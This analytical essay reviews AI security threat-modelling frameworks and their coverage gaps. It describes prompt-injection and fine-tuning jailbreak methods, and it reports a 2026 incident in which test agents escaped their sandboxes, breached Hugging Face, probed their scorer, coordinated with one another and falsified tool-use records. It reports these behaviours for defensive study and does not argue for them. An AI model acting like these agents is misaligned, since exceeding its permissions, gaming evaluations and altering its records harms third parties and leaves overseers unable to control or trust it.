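The owner answers 33 questions with one attacker in mind. Eleven are about how severe various outcomes would be, such as a wrong output for an input of the attacker's choice. Eighteen concern what makes an attack feasible, including how easily the attacker can alter the training data and what feedback the model gives. The other four cover the model and its task, data and field. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system, so the claims insurer might see a question about forged repair bills instead of one about "specific inputs".

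FRAME then combines the answers with two resources that Shapira and colleagues prepared in advance. One is a list of attacks that shows which conditions affect each attack and what harm it can do. The other is a data set of attacks from papers published since 2010, with success rates and the conditions of each experiment. For each attack, the calculation has four parts:

1. **Feasibility.** FRAME multiplies the owner's answers, each scaled from 0 to 1, for the conditions that are relevant to the attack. It takes the logarithm of the product and rescales the results so that the hardest attack on the list gets 0 and the easiest gets 1. It does this separately for digital and physical versions.
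2. **Success rate.** FRAME looks for experiments that match the attack and the system. If there is no exact match, it relaxes the criteria in stages and takes an average that gives closer matches more weight.
3. **Likelihood.** For each version, the likelihood L is the feasibility multiplied by the success rate. FRAME combines the two versions as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).
4. **Risk score.** FRAME multiplies the combined likelihood by an impact score I and by 10, with a maximum of 10.

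For example, if a digital attack on the fraud model has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.6, L is 0.48. If the physical version, which uses photographed documents, has a feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.2, L is 0.1. The combined likelihood is 1 − 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.532. If I is 0.9, the risk score is about 4.8.

The paper's formula for impact appears to contain a misprint. It multiplies together one minus the severity of each outcome, so an attack with a single outcome of severity 0.9 would have an impact of only 0.1, and its risk score would fall from 4.8 to about 0.5. Shapira and colleagues say that impact should rise with severity, which it would if the formula were one minus that product. The software probably uses this corrected formula, because an evasion attack on an email security system scored 7.48. The printed formula could produce that score only if the owners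 had rated the outcome as fairly harmless, but they considered it one of the most serious.

FRAME also gives some attacks a score of zero. White-box attacks get zero if the attacker doesn't have complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings, and attacks that need the model's output scores get zero if the model never reveals them. The claims insurer's customers see only whether a claim has gone through, so FRAME would leave mainly two kinds of evasion, which make a useful shortlist for testing the fraud step. In one, the attacker varies a claim and watches the decisions. In the other, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and looks for claims that fool it.

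Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, including an email filter, a satellite communication system and a model that ranks product reviews. The people who worked on each system said whether they agreed with the most serious threats on FRAME's list. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then discussed each case and filled in a questionnaire together. On average, they rated the accuracy of the rankings 9 out of 10. The top attacks on each list averaged 9.2 for the accuracy of their scores and 8.9 for relevance.

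The marks are high, but the experts gave them after seeing FRAME's output. People find it easier to agree with a plausible ranking than to produce the same one independently, so Shapira and colleagues go too far when they call this "independent agreement". The evaluation would have been more convincing if the experts had ranked the attacks first, or if some of them had unknowingly received a shuffled list. It also didn't compare the scores with later attacks, though that would have taken years. A language model extracted the underlying records from the papers, and a manual check of 50 found an average accuracy of only 0.8. More than half of the publications concern computer vision, so an insurer whose fraud model uses tables of numbers may often have to rely on distant matches.

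The rescaling always gives the easiest attack on the list a feasibility of 1, even if the insurer makes every attack ten times harder. FRAME's scores can therefore rank the threats to one system, but they are a poor guide to whether that system is safer than another, or safer than it was last year. The scores aren't probabilities either. A score of 4.8 doesn't mean a 48% chance, so the team can't enter it in the calculation for the claims assistant.

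Shapira and colleagues also show how FRAME might reassess a system after adversarial retraining, a defence in which developers train a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them, but their arithmetic looks wrong. For the model that ranks reviews, the top evasion attack scored 5.984. They multiplied this by 0.3, the attack's success rate after retraining, and got 1.795, which moved the attack from first place to fourth. But the original score already included the success rate from before retraining, so the correct factor is the new rate divided by the old one. If the old rate was 0.6, the factor is 0.5 and the new score is about 2.99. The evasion attack would still rank first, ahead of an attack that slows the system down, which scored 2.849. The order in the paper is right only if the old rate was above about 0.63. A team that followed it could mistakenly spend its next budget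 on defending against the slowdown attack while the evasion attack still ranked higher.

For the claims assistant, the most serious omission is that FRAME's list of attacks doesn't include prompt injection. For a system with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest completing the questionnaire once per model and merging the results into one list. The insurer would then have scores for attacks on the fraud model and on the language model, but no score for an attack that goes through both. The experts who reviewed FRAME asked for a question about how many queries an attack needs. That would help here because each query to the insurer's fraud model is a claim that somebody has to file. Without that question, FRAME would give the same score to an insurer that accepts three claims a year from each customer and one that accepts 3,000.

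## Threats that the frameworks miss when used together

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to identify the threats a team would still miss after combining the published frameworks. They compare the frameworks with separate lists of threats or with the research literature. Coverage here means the share of threats on a stated list that a framework addresses under a stated scoring rule, so the results depend on who wrote the list and what counts as addressing a threat.

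### Average and joint coverage

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a NIST request for information, contains the largest comparison. It scores 16 frameworks, including ATLAS and OWASP's work on agents, on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats. The threats fall into nine categories and apply to systems in which several agents share memory, exchange messages and delegate tasks to one another.

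The lowest average marks across all 16 frameworks were 1.231 for non-determinism (the same input can lead an agent to different actions) and 1.340 for data leakage. Five threats were not covered by any framework, and no framework achieved "majority coverage" of any category. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also led for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office led for development and operation.

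The figure of 65.3% seems to contradict the claim about majority coverage. A framework's overall share is an average of its shares in the nine categories, weighted by their size, so a framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover at least that much of some category. The likeliest explanation is that 65.3% is an average mark divided by the maximum mark. Nguyen and colleagues expected a minimum average of 2, and the weakest categories scored a little over 1, so the scale probably runs from 1 (no coverage) to 3 (full coverage). An average mark of 1.96 is 65.3% of 3. On that measure, however, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. If no coverage counts as 0 and full coverage as 1, OWASP's result becomes

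(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48

or just under half. "Majority coverage" would then mean an average mark of at least 2, which OWASP narrowly missed. This explanation requires OWASP's marks to be close to 2 in nearly every category, since no category could be high enough to make up for a weak one. That is possible but a little surprising, so the explanation is only probable. On the same rescaled measure, the average framework covers about 12% of non-determinism and 17% of data leakage.

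These averages describe a typical framework used alone. A team that uses several needs to know the joint coverage, which is whether at least one of its frameworks addresses each threat. If sᵢⱼ is the mark of framework j for threat i, then

average mark for threat i = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢ₁₆) / 16

best mark for threat i = the largest of sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …, sᵢ₁₆

A threat can have a low average score even if a few frameworks cover it fully. An average of 1.231 means that the 16 frameworks together scored 16 × 0.231, or about 3.7, points above the minimum for a typical non-determinism threat. Two frameworks with full coverage would contribute four points even if the other 14 ignored the threat. A team using those two would have good coverage of non-determinism threats, even though that category has the lowest average.

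If five threats had no coverage, at least one framework touched each of the other 188, or 97% of the list, but joint coverage this high is almost automatic with 16 frameworks. If each had a 20% chance of touching any given threat, independently of the others, the chance that at least one touched it would be 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%, and about five of the 193 threats would remain. Real frameworks are not independent, because they borrow from one another, but the example shows that 188 out of 193 is compatible with frameworks that each miss most of the list. Few teams use 16 frameworks, and three such frameworks would have a joint coverage of only 49%. A threat also counts as touched if it has a single partial mark, which overstates protection in much the same way as a chained crosswalk does.

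Average coverage is also a poor guide to which frameworks to combine. Suppose framework A covers threats 1 to 60 on a list of 100, B covers 1 to 50, and C covers 61 to 80. B has a much higher score than C, but adding B to A covers no new threats, while adding C raises the joint coverage from 60 to 80. Nguyen and colleagues recommend frameworks partly by their average coverage in each phase, so a team that followed the recommendation could choose two frameworks that address the same threats.

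### A threat list written by a language model

The reliability of a coverage figure depends on the list of threats used to calculate it. Nguyen and colleagues compiled a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters. They then prompted a generative model to look for threats to each component and connection in the description, which produced about 1,700 candidates. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. At five minutes per candidate, that review would have taken about 140 hours.

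The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from the risks that NIST and others had already documented for single models. This was a reasonable way to avoid repetition, but it excluded many of the threats that existing frameworks handle well. A framework could handle every familiar attack and still score low. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the frameworks cover the full range of threats.

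The instruction may also have encouraged the model to present ordinary problems as new threats. One entry describes customer-service agents that keep feedback in separate databases, so nobody notices how many agents a refund request passes through. Another describes annotators in three regions who teach agents different manners. Both problems could annoy customers, but a catalogue of attacks does not need to include them.

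Timing may also have affected ATLAS's marks. The comparison describes the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which had 14 tactics, and MITRE began adding techniques for agents in September 2025. If the marks refer to the same release, they understate what ATLAS covered when the comparison appeared in March 2026.

The low mark for non-determinism is plausible anyway, because catalogues organised around attacks have no obvious place for an agent that behaves unpredictably. The other results are best treated as places to look. They also leave open what a team should do about an uncovered threat, which depends on the kind of gap:

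| Kind of gap | Example | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | A provider secretly serves a cheaper model than the customer pays for | A new entry, or another framework that already has one |
| Entry too coarse to choose a defence | "Prompt injection" covers attacks that need different remedies | A narrower framework |
| Interaction between entries | A shared cache reveals what protected hardware was meant to hide | An analysis of the particular system |
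| Entry without a tested defence | A planted text makes a model run up huge costs | Experiments |

### Missing entries

Most frameworks assume that the company running the model is on the defender's side. *From Models to Services* compares seven groups of standards and regulations, including the 2025 OWASP list, ATLAS and the EU AI Act, with six security goals. None of the seven fully covers what it calls service integrity, which means that customers get the model they pay for and an honest bill. For every input x in an agreed workload, it requires

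D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

M\* is the model named in the contract, and S is whatever actually produces the responses. D measures the difference between their output distributions, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. The amount charged is c, the published price list is π, and the number of tokens actually used is τ. A provider breaks the first condition by substituting a cheaper model and the second by overstating the token count.

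Some evidence suggests that the first condition fails in practice. *From Models to Services* cites a mid-2024 audit of nine providers that served Meta's Llama models. Of 31 endpoints, 11 produced outputs with a different distribution from that of Meta's released weights. The differences may be mistakes rather than fraud, but the customer gets a different model either way.

Billing is harder to check because some services charge for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. If an answer has 500 visible tokens and 5,000 hidden ones, a provider that reported 6,000 hidden tokens would raise the bill by 18% without changing the answer.

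A framework could easily add an entry for this, and OWASP has partly done so. The supply chain entry in its 2026 list includes a model that is not what its supplier claimed, which seems to cover substitution but not false billing. Customers could still do little about either problem. The only defence in the study that they can run themselves compares samples from the service with samples from the reference weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it caught the typical distortion about three times in four (a median power of 77.4% across a range of distortions). It can't confirm the identity of a closed model, whose weights aren't public, and it can't check the bill for any model.

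Some attacks on models are missing from one framework but present in another. In June 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues listed five that had no entry in ATLAS:

- attribute inference, which reveals an unknown fact about a person in the training data;
- property inference, which reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it;
- prompt stealing, which reconstructs a prompt from the output it produced;
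- adversarial fine-tuning, which uses further training to make a model misbehave;
- Rowhammer, which disturbs bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing the ones next to them.

They matched four of the five with entries in NIST's taxonomy, so a team that used both frameworks would have missed only adversarial fine-tuning. *From Models to Services* describes one such attack, in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It took ten training examples and cost less than $0.20. OWASP's entry on data and model poisoning might cover the case, but a team that reads "poisoning" as something an intruder does could overlook a paying customer who uses the service as offered.

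ATLAS has grown by more than half since September 2025, so it may now have entries for some of the five attacks. But much of that growth concerns agents, and none of the five attacks depends on an agent. A team that relies on ATLAS should search the current file for each attack before assuming that the gaps found in 2025 remain.

A team can combine several newer frameworks and still miss repudiation, which STRIDE has included from the start. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) matches attacks on agents with categories in the 2025 OWASP list for language-model applications, ATLAS and Cisco's taxonomy, and finds no category for repudiation and tampering with records. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does match the poisoning of audit logs with two categories in an OWASP document on agentic threats. The gap therefore applies to teams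 that use only the three frameworks in Kodathala's table, and they can close it by also going through STRIDE.

It is worth closing because agents make it harder to establish who asked for what. If the insurer's assistant pays a false claim, the customer may say that the agent made a mistake, and a log that the agent itself can edit proves nothing. Kodathala proposes a gateway on a separate machine that checks each tool call and records the decision in a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data:

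hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so anyone who alters record 40 must also recompute every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log can do this, and Kodathala acknowledges that the change is then detectable only if a copy of the latest fingerprint exists elsewhere. Kodathala has an interest in reporting the gap because the paper presents a tool that fills it, but anyone can check the omission by reading the three lists.

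### Entries too coarse to choose a defence

NIST's taxonomy covers Rowhammer only loosely, because Kiribuchi and colleagues match the attack with model extraction. The match describes the result fairly, since Rowhammer can help somebody steal a model. But the usual precaution against extraction is to limit the number of queries, which does nothing about a fault in a memory chip. A team could therefore choose the wrong remedy even though a coverage table would show the threat as addressed.

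*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) similarly criticizes taxonomies that sort attacks by type. These may class both a small mathematical change to a model's input and a planted document that corrupts an agent's memory as "adversarial inputs", although the first calls for a change to the model and the second for controls on what enters the memory. The survey instead sorts threats by the part of the system they exploit, using seven layers: the foundation model, planning and reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem of suppliers, and governance.

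*MCP-38* groups its 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol by the kind of remedy they need. For example:

| Attack | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A tool's description contains hidden instructions | Check and clean descriptions before the model reads them |
| A file leads the agent to chain harmless tools into a data leak | Keep outside content apart from instructions |
| A tool changes its behaviour after the user has approved it | Sign the approved version, so that software can detect a change |

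An analyst with a general list could file the first two under prompt injection, and perhaps the third as well if the change consists of new text in the description. Signing does not protect against a description that was malicious from the beginning, and cleaning descriptions does not remove instructions in a file. The incident behind the second row, which the taxonomy dates to early 2025, required no malicious tool. Attackers placed a malicious file in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read it, the file redirected the assistant to another tool, which sent out data from private repositories.

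The 38 threats rest on better evidence than the list of 193, because the researchers kept a threat only if somebody had carried it out, in a laboratory or in the field. But the 38 can't be used to measure how much other frameworks miss, because the researchers gave a separate number only to threats that existing frameworks covered partly or not at all. They also used ATT&CK rather than ATLAS. They object that poisoned tool descriptions would have to go under ATT&CK's Supply Chain Compromise, but ATLAS has techniques for prompt injection that fit this threat better.

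Another framework can fill this kind of gap if it is narrow enough, but a narrow framework applies to fewer systems. *MCP-38* does not help a team that connects its tools without the Model Context Protocol, and a change to the protocol could make some of its entries obsolete. General entries last longer and are easier to remember, so it probably makes sense to search for threats with a general list and use a narrow one only when choosing a remedy.

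### Interactions between entries

Two features that each look safe can be unsafe together. Some cloud services run models on hardware meant to prevent even the provider from reading customers' prompts. Many also use prefix caching, which saves work when two prompts begin with the same words. A prompt whose beginning is cached gets a faster answer, so one customer can guess another's prompt and check the guess by timing the response. *From Models to Services* cites an audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 that detected caching at eight of them, seven of which shared the cache between users.

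Reviewing the hardware and the cache separately can miss threats that arise from their combination, because the hardware review would not cover the cache and the cache review might consider only its speed. Research has the same gap, as only seven of the 120 studies that *From Models to Services* examined cover more than one layer of the service, and none tests how defences at different layers work together. The paper gives protected hardware with a shared cache as an example of an untested combination.

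Permissions can also be harmful in combination. Kodathala's gateway checks each tool call separately, and the paper concedes that a series of permitted calls may still produce a result nobody wanted. For example, an email assistant fooled by an attacker can leak a private message with only two permitted calls, one to read it and one to send it.

Interactions between threats are harder to see when they are spread over time. Chu classifies attacks by when they take effect: during a single call to the model, within a session, across several sessions, or at a level below sessions, such as through a backdoor in the weights. If an attacker poisons an agent's memory in one session and the agent acts on it weeks later, someone who examines either session alone may not notice anything odd.

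Adding entries to a framework won't solve this. A list of 193 threats has 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 possible pairs, and more than seven million ordered sequences of three. Most are meaningless, and which ones matter depends on how a system's parts connect. A team can find the ones that matter with an attack graph of its own system.

Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is hard to dispute if "confined" means that the attack changes nothing the control can observe, but real attacks are often not confined to one layer in this sense. King and colleagues recorded 4,047 agent sessions and collected two kinds of evidence from each. The application evidence was the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript. The kernel evidence was the tools' requests to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or contact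 another computer.

Ten trained or prompted detectors generally did better with both kinds of evidence than with either alone, because each kind was weak on some attacks that the other revealed. A tampered tool that reads a password file and sends it away may leave a normal-looking transcript, but it still has to open the file through the operating system. An attack that crosses layers therefore has more chances to leave a trace. This supports Chu's advice to place controls at several layers, though for a more hopeful reason than the theorem suggests.

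### Entries without a tested defence

OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list resource abuse, in which an attacker makes a model do a large amount of computation. None of the 50 defences that *From Models to Services* examined addresses it. In one attack the paper describes, researchers planted decoy reasoning problems in text that a model would retrieve. The model's answers stayed the same, but on one set of questions it took up to 46 times as long to produce them. The application's developer may have to pay for the extra computation.

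Even without a studied defence, developers can limit their losses by capping spending. But a cap can also help an attacker cause an outage, an effect that nobody seems to have measured here. Suppose that a normal request costs £0.01, the daily cap is £100, and the attack raises the cost of a request in proportion to the time it takes, to £0.46. The cap then stops the service after about 217 requests instead of 10,000.

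The finding also comes from a small sample, since only five of the 120 studies deal with availability and cost. The researchers treat their counts for less-studied topics as lower bounds. With so few studies of any kind on this topic, the absence of a defence among them is less striking than "none of 50" makes it seem.

Defences against well-studied threats are often poorly tested. Twenty of the 50 defences aim to keep a model to its intended behaviour, for example by resisting prompt injection, but only five of those 20 faced a full adaptive evaluation. *From Models to Services* cites later work that broke 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the original tests had usually reported rates near zero. A framework that recommends such a defence lists a countermeasure for the threat but does little to reduce the risk.

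Chu looked for untested areas more systematically, by placing 116 papers from 2021 to 2026 on a grid of seven layers and four time scales. Some papers belong in several of the 28 cells, so there are 144 placements. Three layers (governance, the supplier ecosystem and coordination between agents) have only nine placements, or 6.3%, in their six cells on the two slowest time scales, whereas an even spread would put about 31 there. Across the whole grid, seven cells have no defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of them. No benchmark in the survey tests attacks on the two slowest time scales.

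The shortage of research on slow attacks seems robust, since Chu reports that their share of papers stays below 9% when the coding changes somewhat. The total of seven empty cells means less, because only 18 of the 116 papers are about defences. If each covered 1.24 cells, the average for the whole survey, they would fill at most about 22 of the 28 cells and leave at least six empty, however evenly researchers had spread their efforts. Defence papers may cover more cells than average, which would lower that minimum, but the three empty cells with documented attacks are still better evidence of neglect than the total. One person did all the coding, and the search left out conference talks by hackers and advisories from vendors, where practical defences often appear first. Chu also considers the threats in the neglected region the most severe, but the number of papers is not evidence for or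 against that.

In a recent and fairly broad test, King and colleagues recorded sessions that cover 14 of the 25 categories in two OWASP documents, three of them only partly, and leave the other 11 untested. Each session involves one agent, and the detectors process one session at a time. Some attacks use a poisoned memory file that takes effect in a new session, but the detector does not receive the earlier session in which somebody planted the text. The test therefore omits much of what Chu found neglected, including attacks that spread between agents.

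Another framework can't supply the missing experiments, but an existing one could show more clearly where they are missing. ATLAS already has a maturity field for attacks. A similar field for mitigations could record whether anyone has tested the defence, against which attack, and whether the attacker knew about the defence. If the field were empty, a team would know that the mitigation was a suggestion with no recorded test.

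## Harm from AI agents without an outside attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, though no human had directed them to. Most framework entries assume an attacker. MITRE begins its definition of each of the 16 ATLAS tactics with "The adversary is", and a formal attack objective requires somebody to pursue it. OpenAI's agents took many of the steps that ATLAS describes, but they were part of the company's own system.

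### The July 2026 incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it ran them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July, agents gained access to the internet. They later found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

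METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

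In each task, the agent was instructed to use one particular flaw, but in many tasks that flaw could not produce a working attack. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many agents had already worked out the answers from public material. In their written reasoning, they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by a forbidden route. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI stresses the search for solutions. METR analysed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and 30% in solutions or other agents' records. An AI model made these classifications,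 and the researchers did not check them closely. The agents' motive affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would not stop agents that are looking for the scorer.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check on transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but few held back. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. The researchers had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. They warn that Sol may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

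### The incident at each level

Hugging Face could treat the incident as an ordinary intrusion, since its servers needed the same protection whether or not OpenAI had malicious intent. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events before it knew which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

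OpenAI's position was different because the actions began inside its own test. ATLAS describes most of them well:

| ATLAS tactic | What the agents did | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Read the paper and code behind the test | Good |
| Initial Access | Entered Hugging Face with exposed credentials | Good |
| Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | Ran code, gained higher permissions and reached connected systems | Good |
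| Credential Access, Collection, Exfiltration | Took production credentials and private repositories | Good |
| Defense Evasion | Worked around automated security checks | Partial, because MITRE's definition concerns AI-enabled security software |
| Command and Control | Coordinated through the message board | Poor, because no outsider had compromised the agents |
| Impact | Overloaded a shared service at OpenAI on 4 July, before the attack | Poor, because the outage was a side effect |
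| AI Model Access | Nothing comparable | None, because the agents were themselves AI models |

An investigator could use this table to reconstruct the attack and look for places to interrupt it, but the table doesn't explain why agents with a test to complete started attacking another company.

A system description comes closer to identifying the fault at OpenAI. The sandboxes separated the agents from one another, but they all used the same internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. If a data-flow diagram showed that agents could write to the service as well as read from it, an engineer could find the paths from agent to agent and from agent to internet without imagining a hostile agent.

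OWASP's excessive agency entry covers the shared credentials and the reach of the software service. In OWASP's agentic list, identity and privilege abuse covers the use of other people's credentials, and cascading failures covers the spread of the attack from agent to agent. Rogue agents (ASI10) also applies, unless a team reads it as covering only compromised or malicious agents.

The closest formal objective is the one for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that the designer did not intend:

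maximise E[R(τ)] over all τ in T

Here τ is a sequence of actions, T is the set of all sequences possible in the environment, and R is the agent's expected score. The designer wanted the agent to choose only from A, the smaller set of permitted sequences. When A contains no solution, only sequences outside it might earn a pass.

In the objectives for evasion and poisoning, the attacker gains from the victim's error, but the formula here doesn't include Hugging Face's loss. A defender can still replace R with that loss and ask how much any sequence in T could cause. If no sequence can cause a loss, the agent's goal doesn't matter. This adversarial version is therefore useful for designing a sandbox, although it is a poor description of what the agents were doing.

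Even the reward-hacking formula does not fit all of these cases, because it gives each agent only its own score and leaves out cooperation between agents. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others. OpenAI thinks the agents began communicating because it trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and they carried the habit into settings where it had not provided the tool.

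### Where the goal came from

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO".

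This history does not fit naturally into any of the four levels. The closest match is data poisoning, which also makes a model misbehave through training, but here nobody planted the faulty tasks.

The explanation is plausible but is based on OpenAI's own review. METR's agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

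### The model as a threat actor or an insider

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an article from the security company NCC Group, proposes treating the model itself as a potential attacker. It advises engineers to deny a language model anything they would not give a threat actor. Most of its examples involve an outsider who feeds the model malicious data, but in one, a model in a factory decides when conditions are dangerous enough to stop production. The model might fail to do so through malice or malfunction, and the remedy in either case is a separate system that checks for known dangers and can stop the machines.

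Applying the rule to OpenAI's test would have raised doubts about the shared credentials and the software service. An engineer can use it without any theory of the model's motives, but it gives no guidance on how capable an attacker to assume. OpenAI had already isolated the agents and tested the sandbox, and the agents still got out by using previously unknown flaws. The rule also covers what a single model can reach, whereas these agents pooled what they found. And OpenAI could not have used it to withdraw the credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed, because OpenAI had never granted them.

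Following the rule strictly makes an agent much less useful. An agent that may use only what a stranger could safely use can't read private email or pay an invoice. nccdavid concedes that the safest design, in which a model only takes in data and returns a response, is too limited to remain the norm.

Treating the model as an insider seems more realistic for such agents. An insider has legitimate access and may misuse it, so organisations limit each person's permissions, keep records and require a second person's approval for serious actions. Comparing the agents to insiders would have drawn attention to the shared credentials, which make it hard to tell from a log which agent did what.

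However, some protections against human insiders depend on colleagues who disagree or report wrongdoing. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board before the attack, over 90% took part in it. If two human reviewers each independently miss 10% of dangerous requests, together they miss 1%. Two copies of one model may miss much the same requests, so together they would still miss close to 10%. The agent that accepted another's "GO" had, in effect, obtained a second approval.

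An organisation that treats agents as insiders should also keep its records where no agent can alter them. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its tool use, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR read, or if OpenAI did not count the same attempts.

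### Starting from the unsafe outcome

Hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, begins with an outcome that must not happen and works back to the conditions that could produce it. It needs no adversary. For OpenAI's test, the outcome might be "an agent acts on a computer outside the test". Working back gives conditions such as these:

| Condition | In the incident | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
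| The task has no permitted solution | No model had solved 198 tasks | Give credit for reporting a broken task |
| Training has rewarded forbidden methods | Cheating rose during training | Score how the agent reached the answer |
| Agents can share discoveries | They built a message board | Give each agent a separate software service |
| A warning does not stop the test | On-call staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June | Pause unless somebody shows that the alarm is false |

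The first two conditions would be hard to find in a catalogue of attacks. They also lead to controls that change what agents try to do, instead of only making it harder to do. For example, suppose an agent is given a task it can't complete by permitted methods. A pass scores 1, giving up scores 0, and a forbidden method passes 5% of the time. The forbidden method has an expected score of 0.05, so training favours it over giving up. If an honest report that the task is broken scores 0.1, training favours the report instead.

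If the scorer can't tell broken tasks from hard ones, the credit would also let a model score higher by giving up on any solvable task it has less than a 10% chance of solving. OpenAI plans to reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, which would avoid this problem when the company knows which tasks are broken. It probably won't always know, since ExploitGym's creators did not make their tasks impossible on purpose.

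In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that controls on behaviour, namely its production software and system prompt, could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. In a hypothetical case where each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Reducing each agent's chance by a factor of 100 lowers this to about 2%. The experiment may not predict how a more capable model would behave.

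The same calculation shows why hazard analysis needs to be supplemented with security methods. A safety engineer might estimate how often a barrier fails by chance, but agents that search for a way through will find rare weaknesses much more often than that estimate suggests. If the agents share what they find, all of them can use a weakness that one discovers. Hazard analysis also depends on somebody thinking of the unsafe outcome in advance, and an outcome such as "an agent acts on a computer outside the test" is easier to identify after it has happened.

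OWASP's agentic entries can help with that step, because a team can turn "rogue agents" or "cascading failures" into specific outcomes for its own system. The principle of least agency also draws attention to large computing budgets, a condition that the table omits. OpenAI had given some agents very large budgets, and participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning. Smaller budgets would probably have reduced the risk, but they would also have made the test a weaker measure of the models' full ability.

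### Should security frameworks keep to adversaries?

There is a reasonable case for leaving these harms to safety engineering. ATLAS is useful partly because it is clearly about what attackers do. Entries for impossible tasks and badly designed rewards would make it longer without helping an analyst trace an intrusion. Different people are responsible for the remedies, since a network engineer can't change how a model is trained. The word "adversary" also reminds defenders that attackers adapt, which they can forget when they think in terms of failure rates.

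This argument is good for catalogues but weaker for threat models. A company can use an attack catalogue and a hazard analysis side by side, as long as somebody compares the results. OpenAI's handling of the early signs shows what can go wrong when nobody does. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After the outage in July, security staff treated the problem as a compromised service. They removed the shared credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

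OpenAI acknowledges that the people leading the July response did not understand what the agents' communication meant. The repair closed one route but left in place the impossible tasks and trained habits that could lead the agents to look for another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Conversely, a purely behavioural review could have improved the training but left the service vulnerable to the next model.

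A team can combine the two analyses in an attack graph that starts from everything the agent can already do, such as run code and write to a shared service. The team can trace the steps from there to a harm without assuming that the agent has a motive. Hazard analysis then adds the conditions that would make the agent likely to take those steps, and the team looks for controls on both the steps and the conditions.

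Monitoring can also serve both purposes. OpenAI now has software that monitors agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so an alert may show what an agent is trying to achieve. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors used in its review after learning which behaviour to look for.
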